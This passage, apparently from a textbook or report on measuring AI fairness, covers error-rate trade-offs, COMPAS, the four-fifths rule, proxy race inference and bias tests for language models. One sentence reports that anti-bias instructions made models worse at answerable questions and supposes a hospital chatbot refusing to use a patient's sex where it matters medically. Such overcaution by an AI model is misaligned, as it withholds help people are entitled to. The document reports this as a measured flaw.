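Here d measures how much applicants i and j differ in ways that matter for the job, and the constant L limits how far their scores can differ for a given d. Someone who lost an interview to a nearly identical rival would choose this definition. Agreeing on d is difficult because somebody has to decide whether, for example, two years spent caring for a parent makes one applicant less suitable than another.

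Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have had the same chance of an interview if they had belonged to the other group:

P(shortlisted if in group A | this person) = P(shortlisted if in group B | this person)

Counterfactual fairness appeals to people who think discrimination is about the reasons for a decision, not its overall results. Changing the name on a CV is a rough test. But belonging to group B may also have affected which school the person attended and which jobs they got, so a full test needs a causal model of those effects, and experts may disagree about the model. The table of counts can't show whether the tool meets either of these definitions.

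### Why equal precision leads to unequal errors

Chouldechova proved that predictive parity and equalised odds conflict when base rates differ. The proof only requires counting the people in a group of N applicants with base rate p. FNR is the share of qualified people the tool misses, FPR is the share of unqualified people it shortlists, and PPV is its precision.

1. The tool correctly shortlists pN × (1 − FNR) people.
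2. These people make up a share PPV of the shortlist, so the number of false positives is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The group has (1 − p)N unqualified people. Dividing the false positives by that number gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the base rates, which the employer can't change by adjusting the tool.

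The employer can choose which inequality to accept. The first three rows below show the three possibilities Chouldechova lists. The last row shows the best possible result under demographic parity if the tool keeps treating group A as it does now.

| | People shortlisted (A, B) | Sensitivity (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | Precision (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal false positive rates (the tool as built) | 500, 200 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 80%, 80% |
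| Unequal sensitivity | 125, 200 | 20%, 80% | 5%, 5% | 80%, 80% |
| Unequal precision | 500, 320 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% |
| Equal selection rates | 500, 500 | 80%, 100% | 20%, 37.5% | 80%, 40% |

The employer could get the results in the second row by keeping a random quarter of group A's shortlist, but it would reject 300 more qualified people. It could get those in the third row by interviewing 120 more unqualified people from group B, which wouldn't help any qualified applicant. It would be better to collect more information about group A's applicants. If that lowered group A's false positive rate to 5%, the tool would meet equalised odds without rejecting any more qualified people, although its precision would then be 94% for group A and 80% for group B.

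Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may sometimes be the best choice, and finds that even a small departure from equal precision allows a much wider range of error rates. One way to make precision unequal is to set a different cut-off score for each group. US employers generally cannot do this in hiring, because since 1991 federal law has forbidden them to use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

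The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if precision is 100%, because the middle factor is then zero and neither group has false positives. For example, a very cautious tool might shortlist 200 people from group A and 80 from group B, all of them qualified. It would meet both predictive parity and equalised odds while missing 60% of the qualified people in each group. A useless tool that shortlisted only unqualified people could also avoid the conflict.

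### The same conflict for probability scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions, called balance for the positive and negative classes, are versions of equalised odds for scores. All three conditions can hold at once only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

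Suppose the shortlisting tool gives a score of 80% to everyone it shortlists, 20% to the people it rejects from group A, and 5% to those it rejects from group B. These scores are calibrated because they match the share of qualified people in each set. Qualified applicants have similar average scores, 68% in group A and 65% in group B, but unqualified applicants average 32% in group A and 9% in group B.

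A short calculation shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people. Then

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which gives x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Suppose a score estimates each person's chance of being qualified, and is calibrated in two groups, so that 70% of the people who score 70% in each group are qualified. If one group has a larger share of qualified people, the average score for qualified people and the average score for unqualified people can both be equal across the groups only if every qualified person scores 100% and every unqualified person scores zero.

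When base rates are equal across groups, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but identical scores are useless for choosing between people. More informative scores may also meet the conditions, but equal base rates don't guarantee that a particular tool will.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates. The same limit applies to human decision-makers, so an employer can't avoid it by replacing the tool with a panel of managers who score applicants.

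### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs grew out of the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. In 2016, Angwin's team at the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias on the basis of its error rates, while Northpointe defended it on the basis of predictive parity. The criminologist Anthony Flores and his colleagues added that COMPAS was calibrated.

Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk. Among defendants with no recorded reoffence within two years, about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. But COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and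 Black and white defendants with high-risk scores were about equally likely to reoffend.

Each side was correct about the metric it had chosen. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have had both equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups.

Some of the gap may have been avoidable. If COMPAS had been equally precise for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, the identity implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Chouldechova estimates that to remove the gap entirely while keeping precision equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffended.

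Some critics argued that a cut-off of 7 would be more suitable than ProPublica's lower one, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance at 7 too. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge explained only part of it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before she adjusted for these differences, and 1.7 times as high afterwards.

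To show what such a gap could do, Chouldechova considered a simple policy under which high-risk defendants get the maximum sentence and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is then

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If the minimum sentence is no prison time and the maximum is 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

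The same gap would mean something different if a high score brought help instead of punishment. US federal probation services use another risk score, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, partly to decide who needs support. A false negative there means that someone who needed help doesn't get it, so sensitivity matters more to the people being scored. The hospital's triage tool is similar, because a flag gets a patient seen sooner.

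Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration crucial for a risk tool but take no position on how to settle the conflict. It seems reasonable for a court to require calibration, because judges need to know what a score means. But even a calibrated score can be a poor basis for an automatic sentence, so the court should also publish the error rates and use the scores more cautiously when a false positive could send someone to prison.

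### The four-fifths rule

When the US Congress debated the Civil Rights Act of 1964, many employers used written tests that kept minority applicants out of jobs, often without evidence that the tests predicted success at work. Employers wanted to keep the tests as a practical way to choose staff, according to *An Overview of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines to give employers one set of standards for checking their selection methods.

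Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes one group, whether or not the employer intended it. The shortlisting tool's impact ratio of 0.40 is well below this 0.80 threshold. If the employer kept group A's shortlist at 500, it would have to shortlist at least 400 people from group B to meet the threshold, and at least half of them would be unqualified.

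The agencies offered the rule as a rough guide for spotting serious differences, not as a legal definition of discrimination, so failing it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. If a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer can defend the procedure by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity (National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally good alternative with less disparate impact.

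The strength of the employer's defence therefore depends on how it defines "qualified". Requiring a pilot's licence to fly aircraft is easy to defend, while requiring a degree to stack shelves is not. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes the same point about AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. This is the same question of validity that arises with other metrics.

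Meeting the four-fifths rule doesn't prove that an employer obeyed the law. An employer could reject a group's strongest applicants out of prejudice, shortlist weaker ones from the same group and still have a ratio above 0.80. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that good overall results don't excuse a discriminatory stage in the selection process. Black candidates in that case had passed a written test at a lower rate than white candidates but were promoted at a higher rate.

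Averages across jobs can hide a problem too:

| | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering jobs | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Support jobs | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.80, with group A lower |
| All jobs | 80 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.88 |

This employer meets the rule overall, although engineers in group B are half as likely to get an interview as those in group A. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study that found AI hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

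The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If an employer shortlists 3 of 10 people from one group and 2 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but shortlisting one more person from the second group would raise it to 1. If a large employer shortlists 50% of 10,000 people from one group and 41% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.82, but the gap of 900 people is far too large to be due to chance. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

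Another weakness is that the result depends on whether the employer counts successes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but people in the second group are five times as likely to fail.

The EEOC now plans to withdraw its version of the guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have published the final rule by early December. Disparate impact would still be unlawful after a withdrawal, because the ban and the employer's defence are both in Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring cases. The guidelines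 were never binding law. EEOC (2026) describes its power to make binding rules under Title VII as limited to procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

Employers would lose an official method for proving that a test is job-related, and it is unclear whether courts would keep using it. The Supreme Court may also change the law, since it is about to review the role of disparate impact evidence in a school admissions case that could affect employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. Meanwhile, some states and cities are adding their own requirements, such as New York City's annual bias audits for automated hiring tools. An employer would be unwise to stop calculating impact ratios or throw away its records.

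### Where unequal base rates come from

If 50% of group A and 20% of group B are qualified, the metrics that compare groups take those rates as given, except for demographic parity and the impact ratio. Many critics consider this their main fault. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) summarises several versions of the objection. One is that equal error rates don't ensure justice when the institutions behind the data are unjust. Another is that evaluators treat race or gender as a fixed label and overlook how institutions collected the data and defined success.

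The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If group B's applicants went to worse schools, the employer might offer training or recruit elsewhere, but changing the tool's cut-off would do little about the schools. If the employer's records are wrong, the fairness metrics are wrong too, and the gap may be smaller than it looks.

Suppose the employer had judged who was qualified from past managers' ratings instead of interviews, and the managers had underrated group B. Group B has 400 qualified applicants, but the records show only 200. The tool shortlists 160 of those 200. The other 200 are recorded as unqualified, and the tool shortlists them at the same 5% rate as everyone else recorded that way, which adds 10 people. Measured against the records, the tool's sensitivity for group B is 80%, the same as for group A, so it meets equal opportunity. Its true sensitivity for group B is 170 / 400,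 or 43%. The cost data in Obermeyer and colleagues' study similarly understated how ill Black patients were.

Chouldechova has the same concern about COMPAS, since the data record only the offences that the authorities detected. According to the FBI statistics she cites, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the gap between the groups' recorded base rates differs from the true gap, and a fairness test based on the recorded rates may mislead.

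Defenders of the metrics can accept all of this and still argue that someone has to find out whom a tool's errors affect. McConvey and colleagues' own study supports that argument. It used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to test six ways of making an early-warning system fairer. Such systems predict which students will drop out so that advisers can offer them help. The college can't change a vendor's model, so all six methods worked outside the model, mostly by adjusting its scores.

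The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the code used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The researchers discovered this by tracking, for each group, the struggling students the system missed and the students it flagged unnecessarily. A single fairness score on a dashboard could have improved while advisers kept missing the same students. The study covered one college and only simulated the limits of a vendor contract, so other systems may behave differently.

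Error rates can't explain why a base rate is low or establish who should address it, as critics point out. But an organisation that stops measuring them won't learn the cause either, and it will no longer know how often its tool misclassifies people. The employer should report the counts for each group as well as the impact ratio, and explain how it decided who was qualified. The 40 qualified people in group B whom the tool rejected could then at least challenge its mistakes, and the other 760 it rejected from that group could challenge the definition of "qualified".

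## Measuring fairness with incomplete data and in language models

The employer in the hiring example had 1,000 applicants in each group and knew which group everyone belonged to. Most organisations have less data, because some groups are very small and many people don't disclose their group. Language models add another difficulty because they produce text instead of a shortlist that someone can count.

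### Small groups

A disaggregated evaluation starts with a list of groups. The employer would include those that discrimination law protects, and perhaps others that the tool could plausibly disadvantage, such as people who learned English as adults. For each group, the evaluation reports the number of people, the selection rate, the gap between that rate and a comparison group's, and a confidence interval for the gap.

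It should also look at intersections (people who belong to two or more groups), because a tool can treat women and older applicants well on average and still reject older women. But two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 combinations. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for this kind of analysis, warns that some will be very small, which makes intervals more important and harder to calculate.

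Suppose the tool selects 250 of 500 applicants from group A and 20 of 50 from group B.

- Impact ratio: 40% / 50% = 0.80
- Gap: 50% − 40% = 10 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.073
- 95% confidence interval: 10 ± 14.3, or about −4 to +24 points

The employer can't rule out that the tool treats the groups alike, or that it puts group B more than 20 points behind. The impact ratio just meets the four-fifths rule, but its interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.14. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from group B. Doubling group A from 500 to 1,000 applicants would shrink the margin only from 14.3 to 13.9 points. The employer would need about 310 applicants from group B to have an 80% chance of getting an interval for the gap that excludes zero.

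The usual methods for calculating confidence intervals fail for very small groups. One popular method, the bootstrap, recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. If a group has five members and the tool rejected all five, every resample also contains five rejections, so the interval has zero width. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cautions against relying on bootstrap intervals for such groups.

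Small samples can even make a gap appear to run in the opposite direction. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated outside audits of a model that predicts whether people on parole will reoffend. The rate at which the model labelled people as future reoffenders was 7 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. With samples of 1,000 people, more than 10% of the simulated results showed the gap in the wrong direction, and with samples of 500, a quarter did.

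New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that auditors use this exemption and argues that it can exclude the people the law is meant to protect. A percentage is also the wrong basis, because the precision of a group's estimated selection rate depends on the number of people in the group. In an audit of 10,000 applicants, an auditor could drop a group of 190, even though that is enough people to estimate the group's selection rate to within about 7 percentage points.

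A tool can be unfair even if the measured gap is small and its interval is narrow, because the data may reflect existing inequalities. The comparison may also be invalid if the data cover only some of the people affected, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns. For example, if an employer can learn who is qualified only by interviewing them, it can't calculate how many qualified applicants its tool rejected before the interview stage.

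### Many groups, and when to act on a gap

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a tool treats everyone equally and the employer runs k independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, then

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64% across 20 independent tests and 95% across 60. The impact ratio has a similar weakness because it compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Suppose a tool selects people at random from 20 groups of 50, at a rate of 50%. By chance, the lowest group's selection rate will typically be near 37% and the highest near 63%, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.6.

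The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the margin around the 10-point gap above would grow from 14 to 22 points, so the employer would be even less likely to notice real discrimination against a small group. A better approach is to choose a few groups in advance for formal testing, and to use data from new applicants to check any surprising results in other groups.

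Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule called statistical actionability for deciding what to do about a fairness gap. The rule is based on the size of the gap, how likely the true gap is to be large enough to matter, how wide the interval is, and how many relevant cases the smaller group has. It recommends fixing the system (mitigating), collecting more data, monitoring or doing nothing. They applied it to 38 audits of standard research datasets and compared its recommendations with those of a rule that uses only the size of the gap.

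| Advice from the gap alone | Advice after weighing the evidence | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | Mitigate | 8 |
| Mitigate | Collect more data | 20 |
| Mitigate | Monitor | 4 |
| No action | Monitor | 2 |
| No action | No action | 4 |

These audits have no known right answers, so they can't show whether waiting was correct in the 20 cases. In simulations, where the truth was known, the new rule reduced the rate of false alarms from 37% to 4% and the rate of missed bias from 16% to 5%. The average penalty for its decisions fell by only 19%, presumably because waiting is penalized too. The rule did badly when real bias was rare. In that situation, a version that Fan and Wang had calibrated on other data incurred a 54.5% higher penalty than the best available rule, because it seldom gathered enough evidence to act.

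"Collect more data" can also become an excuse for delay. If 50 people from group B apply each year, the employer will take about six years to reach 310. It should set a deadline and meanwhile have someone read the 30 rejected applications from group B. If the remedy takes little effort and is easy to undo, such as dropping a question that has little to do with the job, the employer doesn't need to wait for statistical proof.

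### When the organisation doesn't know who is in which group

The obvious way to get missing demographic data is to ask people for it. LinkedIn invites its US members to report their race or ethnicity, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 6% have done so. People who answer may differ from those who don't, so LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. It found that it could recover the direction of a bias but could not reliably estimate its size.

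Even a few missing answers can change the measured gap between groups. Suppose an employer shortlists 40 of 100 women, 50 of 100 men, and 15 of 20 applicants who didn't give their sex. The gap among people who answered is 10 percentage points. The true gap would be about zero if the 15 were women and the other five men, but about 18 points if the 15 were men and the other five women. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends disclosing the number of people whose group is unknown, which New York City already requires for hiring audits.

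Asking people about traits such as race may also be illegal. US lenders must collect an applicant's race for mortgages but generally may not for other loans. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, but amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 widened the exception for finding and correcting bias. The processing must be strictly necessary for that purpose, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new permission as exceptional.

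Organisations that can't ask often guess from names and addresses. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on who has a surname with figures on who lives in an area:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose also that 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population live in a certain area. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is then 0.4 × 0.03 / (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 67%.

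The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which is false when relatives live near each other. It also works poorly for rare surnames, because the census tables leave out names shared by fewer than 100 people (*ℓBISG*, 2026). According to *STRATA* (2025), it misclassified 15.1% of voters in Florida and often classified members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white.

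The overall error rate is 15%, but the errors fall unevenly. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. This version classified 65% of the 433,825 Black voters as Black and 32% as white. About a quarter of the people it classified as Black were not Black.

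Such errors usually make a gap look smaller because they mix the groups. Suppose an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, but 26% of those it classifies as Black are white and 11% of those it classifies as white are Black. The measured rates will be 48.9% and 42.6%, a gap of 6.3 points instead of 10.

But the errors can also inflate a gap, because the method relies on where people live and the decision under test may do so too. Xin and colleagues linked the voters to average car insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when it was inferred, an overestimate of 29%. Inferred race understated the difference for Asian voters by 14%, and an auditor without self-reported data would not know whether a gap was overstated or understated. These prices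 could vary by race only through postcode, age and sex, so the data were unusually likely to show distortions linked to location.

Regulators disagree about whether inferring people's demographics is acceptable. Xin and colleagues note that Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers allow it. New York City forbids employers to infer demographics in the historical data for their bias audits, according to Workforce Bulletin's *New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Publishes FAQs*.

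Some companies bring in a third party so that nobody holds both the demographic data and the decisions. Airbnb used one to estimate demographics when it measured whether hosts accepted guests from some groups less often. This protects privacy only if the third party keeps the data safe, and a third party that guesses demographics from names will make the same kinds of errors as a company that does so itself.

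LinkedIn separates the data within the company instead. One team holds the race probabilities, mostly from BISG, and another holds the scores of the AI system under test. Their software matches members using encrypted identifiers, then adds up the encrypted scores, weighting each score by the member's probability of belonging to a group. A member with a 67% probability of being Black counts as 0.67 of a person in the Black average. LinkedIn decrypts only the totals and deletes the individual records. It also randomly changes about 5% of the self-reports beforehand, so nobody can be sure what a particular member answered.

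Osoba and colleagues report low bias in two ranking systems, but LinkedIn's test was lenient. LinkedIn reported a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals didn't overlap. If two groups each have a margin of 3 points, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 6 points, whereas a direct comparison would detect a gap of about 4.2. For one system, LinkedIn also combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single group, which could hide a problem affecting only one of them. It also had to exclude residents of some states because of local privacy laws.

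The system was expensive to build, with testing and debugging alone costing at least ten times as much as for comparable software run by one team. An organisation that only needs to give an auditor a table of counts can protect privacy more cheaply by adding random noise to the counts. In Zaccour and colleagues' simulations, the fairness results stayed reliable under strong privacy protection when the table covered more than 5,000 people. With 1,000 people, the protection had to be weaker to keep the results reliable.

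Most employers would do better to include an optional question on the application form, where the law allows one, and store the answers where hiring managers can't see them.

### Bias tests for language models

One way to test a language model is to give it two prompts that are identical except for a name or another sign of group membership. A consistent difference in the answers must then come from that change. Social scientists have long tested employers the same way, by sending them matched CVs.

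In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and similar details to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight language models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones. Other studies from the same period found gaps in the opposite direction. All of these models are now out of date, but the disagreement is a good reason for employers to test a model on their own task instead of relying on someone else's result.

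Matched prompts detect only the influence of the details that differ between them. Software that deleted names before rating applicants would pass a test that swaps names. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict both fairly accurately from the remaining text.

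Newer models still make different choices for different groups. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play fictional people who differed in race, gender identity or political ideology. Each group had 20 characters, and each character chose between two actions in an everyday situation. The researchers collected 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. In one, 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other groups did. In nearly half of the situations, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice, which suggests that the model was relying on stereotypes.

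The researchers were looking for such cases, so the 506 they found can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. They tried 804 combinations of activity and group type, rewrote a situation up to three times if it showed no difference, and didn't correct for the repeated tests. That procedure could produce up to about 150 cases by chance alone. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 506, though, because Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max put the groups in the same order in more than 92% of the 306 situations they were given. The study measured how a model imitates members of a group and didn't test how an assistant treats a real user from that group.

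Question sets are cheaper to run. BBQ, the test with the item about Maria and John at the gym, has 58,492 questions, according to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025). Some give too little information, so the right answer is "unknown", and others include the missing fact. *PakBBQ* (2025), which adapts the test for Pakistan, gives the usual formula:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

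For questions with too little information, evaluators multiply this by the share of wrong answers. If a model correctly answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 such questions, and 80 of its other 100 answers follow the stereotype, its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.1 = 0.06. A score of zero means no bias in either direction, but a model that answered at random would also score about zero.

Evaluators should report accuracy separately for questions the text answers and questions where the correct answer is "unknown". *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) found that instructions meant to reduce bias made two Llama models better at the second kind but much worse at the first. A hospital chatbot with the same fault might refuse to use a patient's sex even where it matters medically. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that published scores are also hard to compare, because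 researchers calculate them in different ways and rarely check whether a model answers consistently.

For the hospital, differences in the quality of answers matter more than stereotypes about gyms. Suppose doctors write 200 questions in two versions, one in fluent English and one as a patient with limited English might put it. The chatbot recommends the right level of care for 170 of the fluent versions (85%) and 156 of the limited-English versions (78%). It gets only the fluent version right for 24 questions and only the limited-English version right for 10. Comparing the answers in pairs gives a gap of 7 percentage points with a margin of error of 5.6, so the chatbot probably serves patients with limited English less well.

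It is still largely unknown whether general bias scores predict unfair treatment in real use. None of the studies above compared a model's score with what later happened to people. One conceptual reason for doubt, from Truong and colleagues, is that the link between generated text and any benefit or harm to a person is often unclear. For example, nobody loses a job or a doctor's appointment when a model wrongly answers a question about who is strong. Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy seems to depend heavily on reasoning ability. A good score is weak evidence that a hospital or employer can use a model safely, although a bad score is a reason to investigate it. The matched test on the hospital's own questions is better evidence, but it doesn't show what patients do with the answers.

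### An employment agency in Barcelona

Even a good test of a model can miss unfairness that arises elsewhere in a hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes an audit of Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. The auditors used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

The process has seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns it into keywords and filters. The analyst then searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, which returns a list of matching profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist from this list, and the employer makes the final choice. The auditors compared the candidates with the city's workforce, then compared selection rates at different stages, broken down by salary, sector, type of contract,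 age and other factors.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who stopped there would have found nothing wrong. The shortlisting rates looked different:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
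| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The agency also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than for men, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, it shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them or failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

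The gaps in the table for full-time and mid-salary jobs remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the same candidate can appear in many records, so the tests probably overstate the certainty somewhat. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but this figure is based on 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist. Gender was missing from 24% of all records.

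The audit can't show who or what caused the gaps. The records don't include candidates' qualifications, the vendor didn't disclose how TalentClue ranks people, and the agency kept no record of the keywords or filters its analysts chose. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, so an analyst could have excluded older women. The audit also doesn't prove that TalentClue would have passed a separate test, because nobody outside the vendor could run one.

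Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies record their search terms and, before buying a platform, require access to its documentation and evaluation results. Barcelona Activa should also save the filters used in each search and the profiles it returned. An auditor could then repeat old searches without the sex and age filters and count how many more women and older candidates appear.

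## Measuring effects on society

Many of the effects people fear from AI, such as lost jobs and swayed elections, build up from many systems at once. Barcelona Activa had records of the people it shortlisted or passed over, but no single organisation has records of the people these wider effects reach. An evaluator can measure some of the causes in a model before anyone uses it, but the effects appear only after people start using it.

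### Properties of a model and effects on people

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) separate these two levels in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They developed their scheme in workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. An evaluator can examine the lower level's seven categories in a model that has no particular application yet, or in the way its developer built it.

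| Category | What an evaluator can measure | A known difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations in text or images | Tests can flag neutral facts about a group as stereotypes |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hateful, violent or sexual output | Automatic scoring tools flag harmless mentions of minority groups and miss coded insults |
| Unequal performance | Accuracy by language, dialect or group | Widely spoken languages have more tests |
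| Environmental cost | Energy use and emissions | Researchers disagree about what belongs in the total |
| Privacy | How much personal information from its training data a model reveals | Checking may require access to that data |
| Financial cost | Spending on computing, storage and labour | Estimates often cover only computing |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay, conditions and psychological support for people who label data or review violent material | Contractors employ many of these workers, and developers document little |

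Financial cost is on the list because it limits who can build or use AI. Vendors often charge by the token, a short piece of text, and some languages need more tokens than others to express the same thing. So the same question can cost more in one language than in another.

The upper level covers effects on people and society, in five groups: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider environment, including gaps in access to AI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses bias to illustrate the difference between the levels. Measuring stereotypes in a model's output belongs to the lower level, while linking them to discrimination in society belongs to the upper level and requires evidence about people.

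A bad result at the lower level doesn't always lead to harm. Poor advice in Polish from the hospital's chatbot will harm Polish speakers only if they use the chatbot and nobody corrects the advice. Harm can also follow a good result, because nurses can still lose their jobs to an accurate and unbiased chatbot.

### An impact assessment, step by step

Suppose the hospital plans to have its chatbot handle half the calls to its phone line. An impact assessment starts by listing the people this could affect. The list begins with callers, including those who insist on a nurse and may wait longer for one. The nurses could lose shifts, or be left with only the hardest calls. Patients in the emergency department, even those who have never used the chatbot, could wait longer if it sends more people there. The list also includes people further from the hospital, who labelled the vendor's data or live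 near its data centres.

The hospital then writes down how each effect would come about. For example, the chatbot might be more cautious than the nurses, so more callers with minor complaints would come in, and everyone would wait longer. Staff can check each step separately. If the chatbot is no more cautious than the nurses, the hospital can give this effect a lower priority, but it should keep an unlikely effect on the list if the harm would be severe.

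Each remaining effect needs an indicator and a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the chatbot.

| Possible effect | Indicator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
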